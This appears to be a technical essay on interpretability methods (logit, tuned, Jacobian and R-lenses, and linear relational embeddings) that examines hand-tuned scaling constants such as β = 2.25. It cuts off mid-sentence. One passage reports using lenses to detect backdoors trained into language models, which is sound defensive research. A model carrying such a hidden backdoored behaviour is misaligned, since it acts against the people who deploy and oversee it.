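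Researchers have fitted per-layer scaling values for image classifiers. In *Layer-Stack Temperature Scaling*, Khalifa, Mozer and colleagues (2022) trained a linear classifier on each of several layers, multiplied each classifier's logits by its own number between 0 and 20, and summed the results. They fitted these numbers on held-out images. This improved calibration and also accuracy, which an ordinary temperature cannot improve. But the numbers reflect how much each layer adds to the combined prediction, so a layer that adds little gets a low number even if its own probabilities are perfectly calibrated. *Synthetic Benchmarks Overstate Forward-Forward Scaling* (2026) describes image networks that learn a temperature for each layer during training, within limits set by hand (0.5 to 2 for one architecture, 0.1 to 2 for another). *DiCal* (2026) uses a language model's middle-layer predictions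 to fit only one temperature, for the final output.

Most work with the logit lens leaves the temperature T at 1. *PermaFrost-Attack* (2026) sets it to 0.6 or 0.7 and reports curves of the same shape at both values, but the two are too close together to be a strong test of whether the shape depends on T.

### Are middle layers really overconfident?

Leaving T at 1 assumes that a given gap between logits means the same degree of certainty at layer 20 as at the last layer. Some findings depend on that assumption. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (Singh, Goyal and Sharma, 2026) asked three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters whether news articles were real or fake, and followed their answers through the layers with the logit lens. It measured calibration error by sorting predictions into ten groups by confidence and comparing each group's average confidence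 with its accuracy.

In the 32-layer models, the answer appeared around layer 22. Confidence then exceeded accuracy for a few layers before falling in the final layers. Singh and colleagues describe this fall as the model correcting its own confidence. On one dataset, LLaMA-3-8B finished with 87 per cent accuracy and a calibration error of only 0.016.

The last layer's numbers are reliable because the lens gives the model's real output there. The overshoot at layer 26 is harder to interpret because the model never outputs that layer's prediction. The apparent overconfidence could come from the model or from reading the prediction at T = 1.

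A known mechanism would produce exactly this pattern. Some neurons in the last MLP, called entropy neurons or confidence neurons, write strongly into the residual stream, but in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. Suppose the vector before such a neuron acts is (3, 1, 0), and the unembedding uses only the first two coordinates, as the logits of two tokens. After RMSNorm the logits are 1.64 and 0.55, and the top token has a probability of 0.75. If the neuron adds 5 to the third coordinate, the root mean square rises from 1.83 to 3.42. The logits therefore shrink to 0.88 and 0.29, which is equivalent to applying a temperature of 1.87, and the top probability falls to 0.64.

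A logit lens placed just before that neuron would show 0.75 and make the model look overconfident. The missing temperature is a real quantity in this case, so a researcher could check a fitted value of 1.87 against the measured change in root mean square. The effect depends on the normalization. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) describes a version of GPT-2 Medium that replaces each normalization with a linear step, and the three strongest confidence neurons stopped working entirely in that version.

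Not every change in confidence can be explained this way. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) compares models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and finds that their entropy neurons are largely the same. A change in these neurons therefore could not explain the differences in confidence.

Singh and colleagues also found a calibration error that no temperature could fix. When another language model rewrote the articles in the style of different publications, LLaMA-3-8B's accuracy fell from 87 per cent to 37 per cent, below chance, on the worst set of rewrites. With two possible answers, the preferred one has a probability of at least 50 per cent at any temperature, so the calibration error over those two answers cannot fall below 0.13. T = 1 gave nearly perfect calibration on the original articles, so any value that improved calibration on the rewrites would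 have worsened it on the originals.

### Changed directions, constant bias and the tuned lens

Suppose a middle layer stores "cat" along the first coordinate and "dog" along the second, and later layers swap them before the unembedding. The logit lens will then output "dog" whenever the middle layer represents "cat". Raising the temperature only makes the wrong answer look less certain.

Temperature can't correct a constant bias either. Suppose two tokens get logits of (1, 0) or (0, 1) depending on the text, while a third token always gets 2. The third token ranks first for every text. Subtracting 2 from its logit would make the top token depend on the text, but dividing all three logits by T keeps the third token on top.

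The logit lens systematically gives some tokens more probability than the final layer does, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* shows for GPT-Neo-2.7B, an open model from 2021. The paper measures this bias by comparing the lens's average distribution over many texts with the final layer's, which should be the same if the lens is unbiased. The logit lens barely worked at all on some model families, such as BLOOM and OPT.

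The remedy in that paper, the tuned lens, is an affine map for each layer:

$$\text{tuned lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)\big).$$

Training adjusts the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $b_\ell$ to minimize the KL divergence between the resulting prediction and the model's final prediction. $A_\ell$ can undo a change of direction, and $b_\ell$ can cancel a constant bias. The map can also imitate a temperature by adding a component that the unembedding ignores, as an entropy neuron does. As with β, the size of $A_\ell h_\ell$ relative to $b_\ell$ matters, but here it is set by training rather than hand-tuning.

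On BLOOM 560M, the tuned lens had much lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, than the logit lens. But lower error doesn't always mean that a lens has extracted more information from the vector. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic examined this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the July 2026 paper that introduced the Jacobian lens. In the first third of Claude Sonnet 4.5's layers, they found that the tuned lens's matrix was close to the identity, so it left the vector almost unchanged. When they removed the bias $b_\ell$, which is the same for every text, the difference between the tuned lens and the logit lens nearly vanished.

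The problem is different in later layers. To give the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun, a model has to identify the planet as Mars and then recall that Mars is red. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38 per cent of the way through the model, while "Mars" appeared only at lower ranks. The lens had learned to guess the answer from early signs because its training rewards this, which makes it less useful to a researcher looking for intermediate steps.

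Whether these choices matter depends on the use. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), a study of whether open models can be used to explain closed ones, replaced the logit lens with a tuned lens on 100 prompts as a check. The results hardly changed, though the check used a single training run.

### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues wanted a map that nobody trains to predict the output. They asked instead how a small change to a middle-layer vector at position $t$ would change what the model says there or at any later position $t'$, and averaged the Jacobians:

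$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{\,t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

The Jacobian for a single text reflects how the model happens to use a concept in that text. Averaging over a thousand texts of 128 tokens is meant to leave only the model's general tendency to output the concept. The logit lens is the special case in which the Jacobian $J_\ell$ is the identity.

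A full linear approximation would have another term. If $\bar h_\ell$ and $\bar h_{\text{final}}$ are average vectors at the two layers, then

$$h_{\text{final}} \approx J_\ell h_\ell + \big(\bar h_{\text{final}} - J_\ell \bar h_\ell\big).$$

The Jacobian lens leaves out the part in brackets, which is the same for every input at a given layer. Keeping this constant would push every readout towards the same tokens and make the size of $J_\ell$ matter. Doubling $J_\ell$ would then double the input's contribution relative to the constant, and someone might well have found that the lens "works better" with $J_\ell$ multiplied by 2. Without the constant, only $J_\ell h_\ell$ enters the normalization, so a multiplier on $J_\ell$ cancels.

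Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, noticed that the formula averages over later positions while the published code sums over them. The code also skips the first 16 positions of each text, where the vectors are atypical. In a 128-token text, that leaves 112 starting positions, each with between 1 and 112 later positions, or 56.5 on average. If the formula's average counts every pair of positions equally, the two matrices differ only by an invisible factor of 56.5 and give identical readouts. If it averages over later positions first, the matrices differ by more than a scaling factor, because the sum gives more weight to early starting positions.

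The factor has no visible effect only when normalization is the next step. Gurnee and colleagues sometimes test for a single concept by taking the inner product of $h_\ell$ with that token's row of $W_U J_\ell$ and comparing it with a threshold. A factor of 56.5 would matter a great deal in that test, unless they use cosine similarity, which ignores vector length. It would also matter to anyone who steers the model by adding such a row to the residual stream.

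Temperature can still affect the probabilities. Measured by KL divergence, the Jacobian lens was the worst of the three lenses at predicting the model's next token, and through most of the network it did worse than even the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues consider this a feature, since they did not design the lens to predict the output. Differences in scale could also explain some of the gap, because all three lenses ran at T = 1.

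The main comparison between the Jacobian lens and other methods avoids this issue by using only ranks. It uses six sets of prompts with known intermediate concepts that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer, and counts how often these concepts reach the top few tokens at any layer. The Jacobian lens beat the other methods on all six sets, though only modestly on two, and needed only ten texts to win. On multi-step questions, removing its direction for the intermediate concept from the vector also disturbed the output about twice as much as removing the logit lens's direction.

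### Replications and failures

*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, an outside review that Anthropic requested, reports replicating the core claims on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model. The reviewer was convinced that the Jacobian lens beats the logit lens, but expected noise and false positives because an average Jacobian is a crude estimate. The review attributes most of the measured advantage to including later positions in the Jacobian. When the Jacobian covers only the current position, the lens does only slightly better than the logit lens.

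In a test on GPT-2 small, however, the logit lens ranked the model's own next-token prediction higher than the Jacobian lens did at all 11 layers. On GPT-2 medium, it did so at 22 of 23 layers, and at the remaining layer the two lenses differed by only one rank (220 versus 221). Fitting the Jacobian lens to 150 texts instead of 30 didn't help.

The Jacobian lens did worse at next-token prediction, which is consistent with what Gurnee and colleagues reported. It also did worse at predicting the five tokens after that, which counts more against the lens because that task is closer to its purpose. However, these are old models with at most 355 million parameters, and the logit lens works unusually well on GPT-2. The result is good evidence against using the Jacobian lens on these models, but little evidence about models a hundred times larger.

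The same experiment shows that a tuned constant can produce a false success. Keeping only the largest 1 per cent of the entries in $J_\ell$ and setting the rest to zero made the Jacobian lens win at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts, its top prediction was always one of nine tokens, all of them commas, spaces and similar filler. Common tokens are often the right guess, so a lens can score well by predicting them whatever the input. GPT-2's final normalization also adds a fixed vector that favours common tokens. The vector's effect on each token's logit had a correlation of 0.66 with the logarithm of the token's frequency.

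Larger models have a milder version of the problem. Petrowitsch and colleagues used lenses to look for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours trained into a model. They turned the main directions of weight change into lists of tokens. In 10 of 12 settings, the Jacobian lens gave the backdoor's target word a better median rank across layers than the logit lens did. It rarely gave a better rank when they combined the layers, because it raised the same unrelated tokens in many layers.

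A successor, the J++-lens, did better in all 12 settings. It sorts the vectors at each layer into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each, and adds the eight matrices with weights that may be negative. The weights come from a fit, with a stated objective, to questions with known intermediate steps. Multiplying all eight weights by 3 would not change the readout, but changing their ratios would, so each layer has seven visible constants where the original lens had none. The backdoor results are a fair test of these constants because the fitting questions had nothing to do with backdoors.

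### The R-lens and its shared-expert constant

The R-lens, from August 2026, keeps the formula of the Jacobian lens but computes the derivatives differently. The most interesting change concerns normalization. For example, RMSNorm with all gains equal to 1 turns the vector $y = (3, 4)$ into (0.85, 1.13). Scaling $y$ up doesn't change this output, so the true Jacobian of this step multiplied by $y$ is (0, 0). A linear approximation at $y$ therefore puts the entire output of the normalization in the constant term, which the Jacobian lens drops.

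The R-lens treats the denominator as a fixed number during the backward pass. The step then becomes division by 3.54, and applying it to $y$ gives the correct output, (0.85, 1.13), with no constant left over. The result is no longer the derivative of the network, but there is a good reason to use it in a lens that applies its matrix to whole vectors rather than to small changes.

The other changes follow the same principle. Many MLPs multiply two signals together. If the signals are 2 and 3, the output is 6, but multiplying each signal by its derivative and adding the results gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12. The R-lens halves both derivatives, which brings the total back to 6. The ½ is also a scaling constant, but it needs no tuning because it follows from the requirement that the contributions add up to the output.

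In tests on a range of open models, the R-lens found intermediate concepts more often than the Jacobian lens in every model except the smallest, and its advantage grew with model size. For the prompt "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", for instance, it showed "basketball" on the name "Jordan" at layer 4, while the Jacobian lens did so at layer 20. Removing the R-lens's directions from the vectors also generally reduced the models' accuracy more than removing the Jacobian lens's directions. The R-lens is still approximate, because attention keeps its ordinary derivatives and the matrix is an average over many texts.

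Mixture-of-experts models needed one more constant. In these models each layer has many MLPs, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Some designs add a shared expert that is always on. Leaving out attention and normalization, such a layer computes

$$x + c\,E_{\text{shared}}(x) + \sum_i g_i E_i(x),$$

where the $g_i$ are the router's weights and $c = 1$. For the R-lens, the experimenters multiplied the shared expert's output by other values of $c$ and compared a few of them. The purpose they gave was to amplify the shared expert's importance, which describes what the multiplication does without explaining why the shared expert should count for more than it does in the model.

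The final normalization does not cancel this constant, because the constant scales only one term of a sum. Its effect also compounds across layers. If every layer uses $c = 1.5$, an influence that passes through ten shared experts in sequence is multiplied by about 58.

The principle behind the rest of the R-lens can't justify this choice of $c$ either. That principle requires contributions to add up to the output, which is why ½ is the right factor for products, and they add up only at $c = 1$. The R-lens also freezes the router's weights in the backward pass, but that doesn't explain the choice, because freezing them removes an influence that runs through the routed experts and doesn't affect the shared expert.

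The averaging is a better candidate explanation. Different texts use different routed experts, so these experts' contributions to the average matrix may partly cancel and leave noise, while the shared expert contributes to every text. Raising $c$ would then give more weight to the more reliable part of the estimate. If this guess is right, the best $c$ should move towards 1 as the average covers more texts, or if someone computes a separate matrix for each group of texts that use the same experts.

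The R-lens can improve on the Jacobian lens in dense models, which have no experts and therefore no constant $c$. But its largest reported advantage was on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a mixture-of-experts model. To separate the method's contribution to that advantage from the effect of sweeping $c$, we would want the result at $c = 1$ and a score on prompts that weren't used to choose $c$.

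## The factor of 2.25 in linear maps of factual relations

Hernandez and colleagues tried 21 values of β between 0 and 5 on GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, published the score for each, and chose 2.25. The derivation of their map implies that β should be 1, but at 1 the map agrees with the model much less often than at 2.25. By contrast, the result at 1 for the R-lens's shared-expert constant is not public.

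### Building the map

For the text "Miles Davis plays the", let $s$ be the vector at the last token of the name after some early or middle layer, and let $o = F(s)$ be the last-layer vector that predicts "trumpet". If $J_i$ is the Jacobian of $F$ at the example subject $s_i$, averaging the Taylor approximations at the eight examples gives

$$W = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} J_i, \qquad b = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{i=1}^{8} \big(F(s_i) - J_i s_i\big).$$

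When computing each Jacobian, Hernandez and colleagues put the other seven examples before the text so that the model would be likely to answer with an instrument rather than another plausible continuation.

The averaging assumes that $F$ is an affine map plus an error that varies from subject to subject, and that the error and its derivative both average out to zero. Under this assumption, the average Jacobian is the right matrix and the average bias is the right bias, so the argument gives no reason for a multiplier. Hernandez and colleagues blame layer normalization for the shortfall that made them add β.

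β can't be converting units here. If every subject vector were twice as long, the derivatives with respect to those vectors would be half as large, and $Ws$ would come out the same.

Multiplying $W$ by β but leaving $b$ unchanged can make the map wrong at the one point where the true value is known. Suppose, using single numbers instead of vectors, that $F(3) = 10$ and the slope there is 2, so that $b = 10 - 6 = 4$. At $s = 3$, the map gives the correct value of 10 with β = 1, but 17.5 with β = 2.25. Multiplying only the departure from the example, as in $10 + 2.25 \times 2(s - 3)$, still gives 10 at $s = 3$. Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) use this second form in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, with β inside the bias as well. The two versions differ by a vector that is the same for every subject, but that vector can still change which token scores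 highest.

### Faithfulness and causality

The dataset has 47 relations and more than 10,000 facts. It includes 26 factual relations (such as a company's headquarters), 8 commonsense relations (the colour of a fruit), 6 linguistic relations (the past tense of a verb) and 7 social bias relations (the gender a model associates with an occupation). Hernandez and colleagues tested each model only on facts it got right. They repeated the procedure 24 times per relation with different random examples and averaged the results.

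The first score, faithfulness, is the share of new subjects for which the map and the model have the same top token. It checks only the first token of an answer. Many university names begin with "University", so the 69 universities in the dataset have only 37 different first tokens in GPT-J's vocabulary. A match on that relation therefore means less than a match on capital cities.

To compute the causality score, the researchers run the map backwards. GPT-J completes "Miles Davis plays the" with "trumpet" and the same sentence about Cat Stevens with "guitar". The researchers take the output vector $o'$ for Cat Stevens and use the map to calculate the change $\Delta s$ to the Miles Davis vector that should turn $o$ into $o'$. Then they add $\Delta s$ to the Miles Davis vector inside the model and run the remaining layers. The edit succeeds if "guitar" is now the top token, and causality is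 the share of edits that succeed.

### How β changes an answer

Suppose the bias favours "guitar", because guitars were common among the eight example musicians, while the subject term for Miles Davis favours "trumpet" and also "jazz", a word that suits him but is not an instrument. With made-up scores:

| Token | From the bias | From the subject term | Total, β = 1 | Total, β = 2.25 | Total, β = 5 |
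|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| guitar | 5 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| trumpet | 3 | 1.5 | 4.5 | 6.4 | 10.5 |
| jazz | 0 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 11.0 |

At β = 1, the map scores "guitar" at 5 and "trumpet" at 4.5, so it gives the wrong answer. At β = 2.25, "trumpet" scores 6.4 and "guitar" still scores 5. Any β between about 1.33 and 4.29 gives the right answer for this subject. Below that range the bias outweighs the subject, and above it the map loses the information that the answer should be an instrument.

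### The sweep on GPT-J

The averages over all relations rise and fall in the same way. The right-hand column gives the correlation, across relations, between faithfulness and causality.

| β | Mean faithfulness | Correlation with causality |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 0.54 | 0.76 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| 2.25 | 0.59 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.83 |
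| 4 | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.52 | 0.71 |

At β = 0, with only the bias left, the map matches the model 17 per cent of the time, because some relations have only two or three possible answers. Adding the matrix at its theoretical strength raises this to 43 per cent. Tuning β adds another 16 percentage points, so more than a third of the subject term's contribution depends on a number that the theory doesn't supply.

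Mean faithfulness is 0.59 at every value tried from 2 to 3, so 2.25 is more precise than the results justify. The best value also isn't fixed for GPT-J, since *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models* reports 7 for the same model on a different set of relations.

Faithfulness varies much more between relations than with β. At β = 2.25, the map is 98 per cent faithful for comparative adjectives ("big" to "bigger") but only 6 per cent faithful for the chief executives of companies. Hernandez and colleagues conclude that GPT-J retrieves chief executives non-linearly. Tuning β separately probably wouldn't make the map faithful for relations like this one, because Rohweder and colleagues tuned β for each relation on a newer model and still reached only 7.5 per cent on the names of people's fathers.

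β also complicates the comparison with simpler maps. The LRE beat several of them, including a translation, $s + b$, which adds the average difference between output and subject vectors. The translation's formula has no multiplier on $s$. Since the LRE itself loses 0.16 when its multiplier goes back to 1, a fairer test would let the translation have one too. I would expect the LRE to win anyway on most relations, but the margin might well shrink.

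### Measured underestimation in four relations

Hernandez and colleagues also measured how far $W$ falls short without using any score. For two subjects, $s_1$ and $s_2$, they compared the actual change in the output, $F(s_2) - F(s_1)$, with the change that $W$ predicts. They report the length of the actual change divided by the length of the part of the predicted change that points the same way. This ratio would be 1 if $W$ were right.

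| Relation | Measured ratio | Ratio left after multiplying $W$ by 2.25 | Faithfulness at β = 2.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlete's professional sport | 2.5 | 1.1 | 0.76 |
| Category an object belongs to | 3.1 | 1.4 | 0.85 |
| Country's capital city | 4.2 | 1.9 | 0.88 |
| Birthplace suggested by a name | 4.3 | 1.9 | 0.92 |

These measurements are the best evidence that β corrects a real shortfall and does more than raise a score. They are hard to reconcile with the assumption that errors in the slope cancel out when averaged. All four ratios are higher than 2.25, and two are nearly double it, yet setting β to 4.25 for every relation would lower mean faithfulness to 0.54.

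Part of the disagreement may come from the ratio's dependence on direction as well as length. If the predicted change has the right length but points 60 degrees away from the actual one, only half of it lies along the actual change, so the ratio is 2 even though the length is correct. Doubling the prediction would make the total error 1.7 times as large, and the multiplier with the smallest error is 0.5. In general, the multiplier that minimizes the error is the measured ratio times the squared cosine of the angle. At an angle of 43 degrees, a ratio of 4.2 would give a best multiplier of 2.25. This is only a rough guide, because faithfulness depends on the top token and not on the total error, but a ratio of 4.2 doesn't establish that $W$ is 4.2 times too small.

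The two relations in the table with the largest remaining shortfall also have the highest faithfulness, which suggests that the map can work even when the size is wrong. Four relations are too few to establish a trend, but the result makes sense because once the subject term is large enough to outweigh the bias, increasing it further changes few answers.

A map of the wrong size can also be useful. Hernandez and colleagues prompted GPT-J to repeat falsehoods, for example by stating twice that the capital of England is Oslo and then starting the sentence a third time. The model's top token was the true answer in 2 per cent of cases. When they applied the LRE for the relation to the model's vector at the last mention of the subject, the true answer came first in 54 per cent and was among the top three in 71 per cent.

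### Edits larger than the map implies

If the map with β is right, then $o = \beta Ws + b$ for Miles Davis and $o' = \beta Ws' + b$ for Cat Stevens. Subtracting one from the other removes the bias and gives the edit:

$$\Delta s = s' - s = \frac{1}{\beta}\,W^{-1}(o' - o).$$

A steeper map needs a smaller edit to produce the same change, so at β = 2.25 the edit should be 44 per cent as long as at β = 1. Hernandez and colleagues derive this formula but set β to 1 for every edit, because they found that edits had to be larger to work well. They therefore assume that the network responds 2.25 times as steeply as $W$ when they make predictions, but exactly as steeply as $W$ when they make edits. If $W$ were wrong only in scale, the same factor should work for both.

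One innocent explanation for the factor is that Hernandez and colleagues invert only the strongest directions of $W$, between 17 and 243 out of 4,096 depending on the relation. Suppose $W$ multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, and the desired change in the output is (1, 0.1). The exact inverse gives (0.5, 10), a large push along a direction that barely affects the output and is probably estimated badly from the eight examples. Dropping the weaker direction avoids that push and leaves (0.5, 0), which produces (1, 0) and loses the rest of the change. A longer edit can make up for some of the lost strength, but it can't restore the missing directions.

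Another is leakage. The edit changes one vector, at one position, after one layer. By then, attention may already have copied information about Miles Davis to later positions, which the edit doesn't reach. When Hernandez and colleagues replaced $s$ with the real Cat Stevens vector, which involves neither $W$ nor β, success also dropped in the deeper layers, which is good evidence for leakage.

Either problem would make an edit of the correct length too weak. Suppose the logits for "trumpet" and "guitar" are 6 and 4, and the edit should swap them. If only 40 per cent of the intended change takes effect, they end at 5.2 and 4.8, and the edit fails. An edit 2.25 times as long produces 90 per cent of the intended change, and "guitar" leads 5.8 to 4.2. If nothing were lost, the same long edit would overshoot to 1.5 and 8.5, which would also count as a success. The causality score penalizes edits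 that are too short much more than those that are too long, so the success of long edits is weak evidence about the true slope.

The experiment already includes the real Cat Stevens vector, so a researcher could learn more by comparing the length of the edit $\Delta s$ with that of $s' - s$. If the β = 1 edits are about 2.25 times too long, the steeper map is right and the extra length compensates for losses. If they are about the right length, the factor helps prediction but does not describe how the network responds to changes in $s$.

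In a prediction, β sets the balance between the subject and the bias. The bias drops out of an edit, so β could only set the edit's length there. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) uses β only for faithfulness and the number of inverted directions only for causality.

### Choosing β by the agreement between the scores

Hernandez and colleagues chose β = 2.25 because faithfulness and causality agreed best across relations at that value, not because it gave the highest faithfulness. In the main text, they then present this agreement, a correlation of 0.84, as a finding that relations whose maps allow successful edits also have maps that predict well. At the theoretical value of β = 1, the correlation is 0.58.

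This is circular, but the published sweep shows that it did little harm. Maximizing faithfulness alone, without considering causality, would have led to a value between 2 and 3, and the correlation is 0.83 or 0.84 throughout that range. Causality stays the same across the sweep, with a mean of 0.81, because the edits always use β = 1.

The correlation may also rise with β for a reason unrelated to selection. Edits depend only on $W$, but when β is small, the bias determines many of the predictions, so faithfulness is a poor measure of the quality of $W$. Raising β makes faithfulness depend more on $W$ too. Even at β = 0, where the predictions don't depend on $W$, the correlation is 0.30, presumably because relations with few possible answers are easy both to guess and to edit.

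The choice of layer and of the number of inverted directions matters more than the rule for choosing β. Hernandez and colleagues chose both for each relation to maximize causality. They report that the correlation at β = 2.25 fell to 0.74 when they maximized faithfulness instead. Selecting for causality also inflates its average (0.81) relative to that of faithfulness (0.59), so the gap between them is weak evidence that a map too crude to predict an answer can still change it.

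The correlations of 0.85 for GPT-2-XL and 0.83 for LLaMA-13B are weaker independent confirmation than they appear, because Hernandez and colleagues chose β separately for each model, using the same rule. The correlations show that some value of β brings the scores into agreement, but not how well the scores would agree at β = 1. Readers can look that up for GPT-J, because the paper reports the sweep's poor results as well as its good ones.

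## Why that factor is needed: the explanations compared

The sweep shows that β should be above 1 for GPT-J, but not why. Normalization may make the network insensitive to the length of the subject vector. The slope may come from points where the model's answer is already fixed. Averaging the Jacobians may cancel part of the slope. Or the part of the map that is the same for every subject may outweigh the part that varies.

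### A steeper slope and a smaller bias are the same change

The final normalization removes any common factor, so $\beta Ws + b$ and $Ws + b/\beta$ give the same prediction. Suppose $Ws = (0, 3)$ and $b = (6, 2)$, and the two normalized coordinates are the scores of two tokens. At β = 1 the sum is (6, 5), so the first token scores higher. At β = 2 it is (6, 8), so the second does. Halving only the bias instead gives (3, 4), which normalizes to the same vector as (6, 8).

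We therefore can't tell from faithfulness whether $W$ is 2.25 times too small or $b$ is 2.25 times too large. Other evidence suggests that $W$ is too small. The actual changes are 2.5 to 4.3 times the predicted ones, and these ratios don't depend on $b$, because subtracting one output from another removes it. Taylor's formula is also exact at each example subject, so the bias calculated there contains no approximation error. This counts against the last idea in the working note *Explain/get rid of β*, that the bias has absorbed the Taylor approximation's error and shrinking the bias removes it.

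### Normalization hides length

Hernandez and colleagues suspected normalization because the network rescales the subject vector before using it and the output vector before predicting a token. *Linear Decoding of Morphology Relations in Language Models* (Xia and Kalita, 2025) attributes β to the second rescaling alone. The second rescaling can't be the cause, because it happens after the last-layer vector that $F$ computes. It makes the overall size of $\beta Ws + b$ irrelevant, but it can't make one term too small relative to the other.

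The first rescaling is inside $F$, so the Jacobian already includes its derivative. It can still cause errors because dividing a vector by its length is nonlinear. If the output did not depend on the length of $s$, then $Js$ would be zero for the whole of $F$, as it is for a single normalization step, by a special case of Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions. The bias at an example subject would then be the model's entire output for that subject.

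A toy network shows how this can create a need for β. Let $F(s) = s/|s|$, with the two coordinates as scores for "guitar" and "trumpet". The only example subject is a guitarist at (1, 0), where the output is (1, 0) and the Jacobian has rows (0, 0) and (0, 1). A trumpeter at (0.6, 0.8) has a true output of (0.6, 0.8), so "trumpet" should win. The linear map instead gives (1, 0) + (0, 0.8) = (1, 0.8), and "guitar" wins. The "guitar" score should have fallen to 0.6, but its slope at (1, 0) is zero, so the map leaves it at 1. Multiplying the Jacobian by any β above 1.25 raises the "trumpet" score enough for it to win.

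In a real transformer, $Js = 0$ holds only approximately. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream itself, and the same addition changes the direction of a short subject vector more than that of a long one. The length of $s$ therefore somewhat affects later layers.

The working note appears to contain a small test of this prediction. It lists two numbers, z_norm and z_proj, for five countries and their capitals. A formula next to them suggests that z_proj is the length of the matrix term $Ws$. The note doesn't define z_norm, but it may be the length of the model's output vector. If so, multiplying a country's vector by that country's own Jacobian gives a vector only 8 to 13 per cent as long as the output, which is fairly close to zero. Decoding that vector gives nonsense, such as a punctuation mark for Chile.

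The average Jacobian gives a vector about twice as long, and its top token is right for all five countries, with a probability of 94 per cent for Santiago and 13 per cent for Lima. Euler's theorem would explain why the country's own Jacobian fails, which the note calls "weird". Chile's Jacobian maps Chile's vector almost to zero. Peru's Jacobian does the same to Peru's vector, so its product with Chile's vector depends almost entirely on the difference between the two countries' vectors.

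The same note records a failed attempt to compute the map with subject vectors of length 1, along with the observation that the length of $s$ seemed to have little effect on the length of the output. Two other proposals about the length of $s$ were dismissed for the same reason, apparently without a test. So unequal lengths are probably not the problem. If normalization is responsible, it is because the network responds nonlinearly to changes in the direction of $s$.

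That curvature looks too weak to account for the measured shortfall. In the toy network, when the slope comes from one of the two subjects, the ratio of actual to predicted change is $1/\cos^2(\theta/2)$, where θ is the angle between the subject vectors. The guitarist and the trumpeter are 53 degrees apart, so the ratio is 1.25. Ratios of 2.5 to 4.3 would require angles of about 102 to 122 degrees, which seems implausible for two countries or two athletes. If the slope comes from examples that are equally similar to both subjects, the toy network has no shortfall at all. Real networks have many more normalization layers, but normalizing the subject vector still seems unlikely to be the main cause.

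### The slope may come from a plateau

In the tanh example, saturation made the slope at 1.5 too small by a factor of 3.3 to predict the change back to zero. The worked examples in the prompt could cause the same problem for an LRE. If they have already led the model to "trumpet", a slight change to the Miles Davis vector may have little effect.

$F$ ends at the last-layer vector, before the softmax that produces probabilities, so a high probability for "trumpet" doesn't by itself flatten the slope. Any saturation must happen earlier. It could happen in attention, because each attention head also uses a softmax to divide its attention among earlier tokens. If a head gives a token a share $p$, the derivative of that share with respect to the token's own score is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when the share is 50 per cent and about 0.02 when it is 98 per cent. A head that gives "Davis" 98 per cent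 of its attention is therefore about 13 times less sensitive to that token's score than a head that gives it half.

The ratios that Hernandez and colleagues measured would fit this explanation. They point out that adding up the true slope along the straight path from one subject vector to another gives the actual change in the output. A ratio of 4.2 therefore means that the average slope along the path, in the direction of the actual change, is 4.2 times what $W$ supplies. Saturation would produce this pattern if both subjects were on plateaus with a steep stretch between them. For example, tanh has a slope of 0.181 at both −1.5 and 1.5, but its average slope between them is 0.603.

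Saturation would also break the assumption that errors in the slope average out across subjects. If every real subject sits on a plateau, every slope is too small, and averaging over more subjects won't correct the error.

According to one entry in the working note, the map still needed β when the bias was computed at the average subject vector, which could lie between the plateaus. This would be evidence against saturation if the Jacobian was also computed there. But the entry doesn't specify where the Jacobian was computed, so the slope may still have come from the plateaus.

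### Averaging can shorten a vector without weakening the answer

Jacobians from different contexts may respond to the same change in different directions, so that their average is shorter than any of them. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, give a formula for this effect. Let $K$ be the Jacobian for one context $c$ and one distance τ between the input and output positions, and let $v$ be a direction of length 1. If $J$ is the average of $K$ over contexts and distances, then

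$$|Jv| = \rho_c(v)\,\rho_\tau(v)\,a(v),$$

$$a = \mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}|Kv|, \qquad \rho_\tau = \frac{\mathbb{E}_c\,|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv|}{\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}|Kv|}, \qquad \rho_c = \frac{|\mathbb{E}_{c,\tau}Kv|}{\mathbb{E}_c\,|\mathbb{E}_\tau Kv|}.$$

The magnitude $a$ is the average length of the response. The coherences $\rho_\tau$ and $\rho_c$ are between 0 and 1, and measure the fraction of that length that remains after averaging over distances and then over contexts. If two contexts turn $v$ into (2, 0) and (0, 2), the average is (1, 1), which has length 1.41. Each response has length 2, so the context coherence is 1.41/2, or about 0.71.

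Ostrow and colleagues developed the formula for the Jacobian lens. An LRE predicts at only one position, so $\rho_\tau$ is 1 and the formula reduces to $|Wv| = \rho_c(v)\,a(v)$. If the responses for the eight example subjects were equal in length and at right angles to one another, the coherence $\rho_c(v)$ would be $1/\sqrt{8}$, or about 0.35. Restoring the length would then take a factor of 2.8, not far from GPT-J's β.

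However, the measured ratios use only the part of the predicted change that points in the direction $u$ of the actual change, and for that part

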